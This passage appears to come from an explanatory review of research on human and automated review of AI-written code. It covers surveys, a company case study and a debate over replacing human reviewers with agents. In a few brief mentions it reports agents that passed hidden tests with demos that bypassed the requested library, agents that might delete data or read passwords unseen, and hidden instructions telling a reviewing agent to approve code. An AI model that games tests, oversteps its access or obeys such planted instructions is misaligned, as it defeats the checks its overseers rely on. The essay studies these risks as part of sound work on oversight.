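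*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, examines what makes reviewers willing to start a review. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but passing the project's automatic checks was not enough. They wanted a limited change, a reason grounded in the project and some validation beyond those checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged, which test results cannot provide.

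People's behavior may differ from what they report. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small code revisions labeled as written by a human or by AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

A survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), asked about current habits. Respondents could choose several answers:

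- 63% compare the agent's output with the requirements.
- 56% inspect diffs.
- 53% try to understand the approach behind the change.
- 38% rely on automated tests or checks.
- 21% rely on another developer, and 12% on another AI tool.

Reading the code is thus still more common than relying on tests. But 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with the code that agents produce, while 52% said they carefully review most or all of that code, so at least a fifth gave both answers. These respondents may be working harder to keep up, or overstating how carefully they review. When asked what makes review hard, 55% named large changes across many files and 51% named faults in code that looks plausible.

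The survey's sample is not representative, so its percentages are best read as rough estimates. The researchers discarded 251 of the 583 submissions because the respondents had finished too fast to be believable.

An agent can delete data or read a password while it works and leave no sign in the diff, so even a careful reading of the code can miss it. Only 20% of the survey's respondents log or audit agents' actions. Among those who carefully review most or all of the code, 61% often approve at least one type of action, such as running a command or connecting to an outside service, without a close look.

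### A company that doubled its pull requests

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers read less comes from one software company. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company was labeling about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

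The number of reviewers did not keep pace with the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment written by a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

He and colleagues found no clear excess of repairs after AI-written changes were merged, although one would expect more repairs if people had been catching many serious faults. In the two weeks after a merge, the change's author was only 0.6 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature, a difference well within chance. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly.

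This is reassuring about sudden disasters but not much else. The researchers call the link between fixes and earlier changes coarse, because they could not see whether a fix touched the same lines. It would also miss fixes by colleagues and faults that took a month to surface. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and it is unclear whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Reversals fell as a share of pull requests partly because the number of other pull requests grew so much. AI-written pull requests were also less likely to be reversals, but that does not show how often developers had to reverse them.

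Two-thirds of the company's pull requests still had some human review, and automated review expanded at the same time. The study cannot show what would have happened without both.

### Should people still read the code?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that most human review should stop. Reviewers are supposed to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of its code, and he thinks agents can now do all of this faster and more cheaply. He argues that having people check agents' code won't work, because the review queue grows as agents write code faster, and tired reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. He proposes having a separate agent review each change and bring in a person when the agent is unsure or the risk is high.

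His description of tired reviewers is well supported. It fits the silent approvals at He and colleagues' company and the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment who accepted half of the wrong assertions. An approval from someone who has not understood the change provides very little assurance about it.

The case for replacing human reviewers with agents is weaker. The paper reports no new experiment and relies on agents' scores on SWE-bench, but METR's maintainers would have refused about half of the AI patches that passed those tests. It also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same verdict, but VeeReview's model, run at its least random setting, changed 25% of its verdicts when Dautovi and Wu repeated the same input. The models that Cuadron and Gupta tested as reviewers did barely better than chance. Better models may well do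 better, and Zhang and colleagues found that a fresh critic improved agents' work, which supports adding an agent reviewer but not yet removing the human one.

Monperrus answers several objections. A reviewing agent may approve a change without noticing a defect, so he suggests requiring several agents based on different models to agree. It may also miss the same defects as the agent that wrote the code, so for security he would use models that specialise in finding vulnerabilities. A hostile contributor could hide instructions in the code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, and he concedes that nobody has a complete defence against this. Another objection is that only people can judge whether a change suits the long-term design. He replies that reviewers of single changes rarely judge this anyway, and that design documents are a better place to do it.

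The evidence that reading diffs helps reviewers find faults comes mostly from careful readers with small diffs, and it doesn't show that a hurried reader with a long diff would do as well. METR's maintainers worked from diffs and still found faults that the tests had missed. Reading can also expose faults that no user would see, like the one in FrontierCode's warning messages.

The two sides are closer than the paper's title suggests, since Monperrus would still have people review high-risk changes, new designs and legally regulated code. They disagree about routine changes, and it can be hard to know in advance which changes are routine. For example, the function in Willison's database library that failed to make deletions permanent would hardly have looked dangerous.

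The AI team at StrongDM, a company that makes software for controlling access to computer systems, has a rule that people neither write nor review the code. Instead of review, the team uses scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. It keeps these scenarios separate from the code that the agents work on. The scenarios test the software as users experience it, and they are an independent check if the agents cannot see or change them.

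Scenarios share the limits of other hidden tests. Some of Microsoft's agents passed such tests with demos that bypassed the requested library. A scenario also covers only what its author thought of, which is a serious weakness for security. If people never touch the code, it matters less whether they can follow it, which weakens one of the main reasons for reading it. But agents still have to build on the existing code, and they fail more often when it is already broken. The rule shows that a company is willing to work this way, but it doesn't show that the company's software has fewer faults.

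A fair test would randomly assign similar pull requests to either a human reader or agents and scenarios, then count the faults in each group over the following months. None of these studies did that. For now, most projects with written AI policies require human involvement. Rahman and colleagues cite a count that found such policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of those 118, 74% required human involvement, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 51% required contributors to disclose them.
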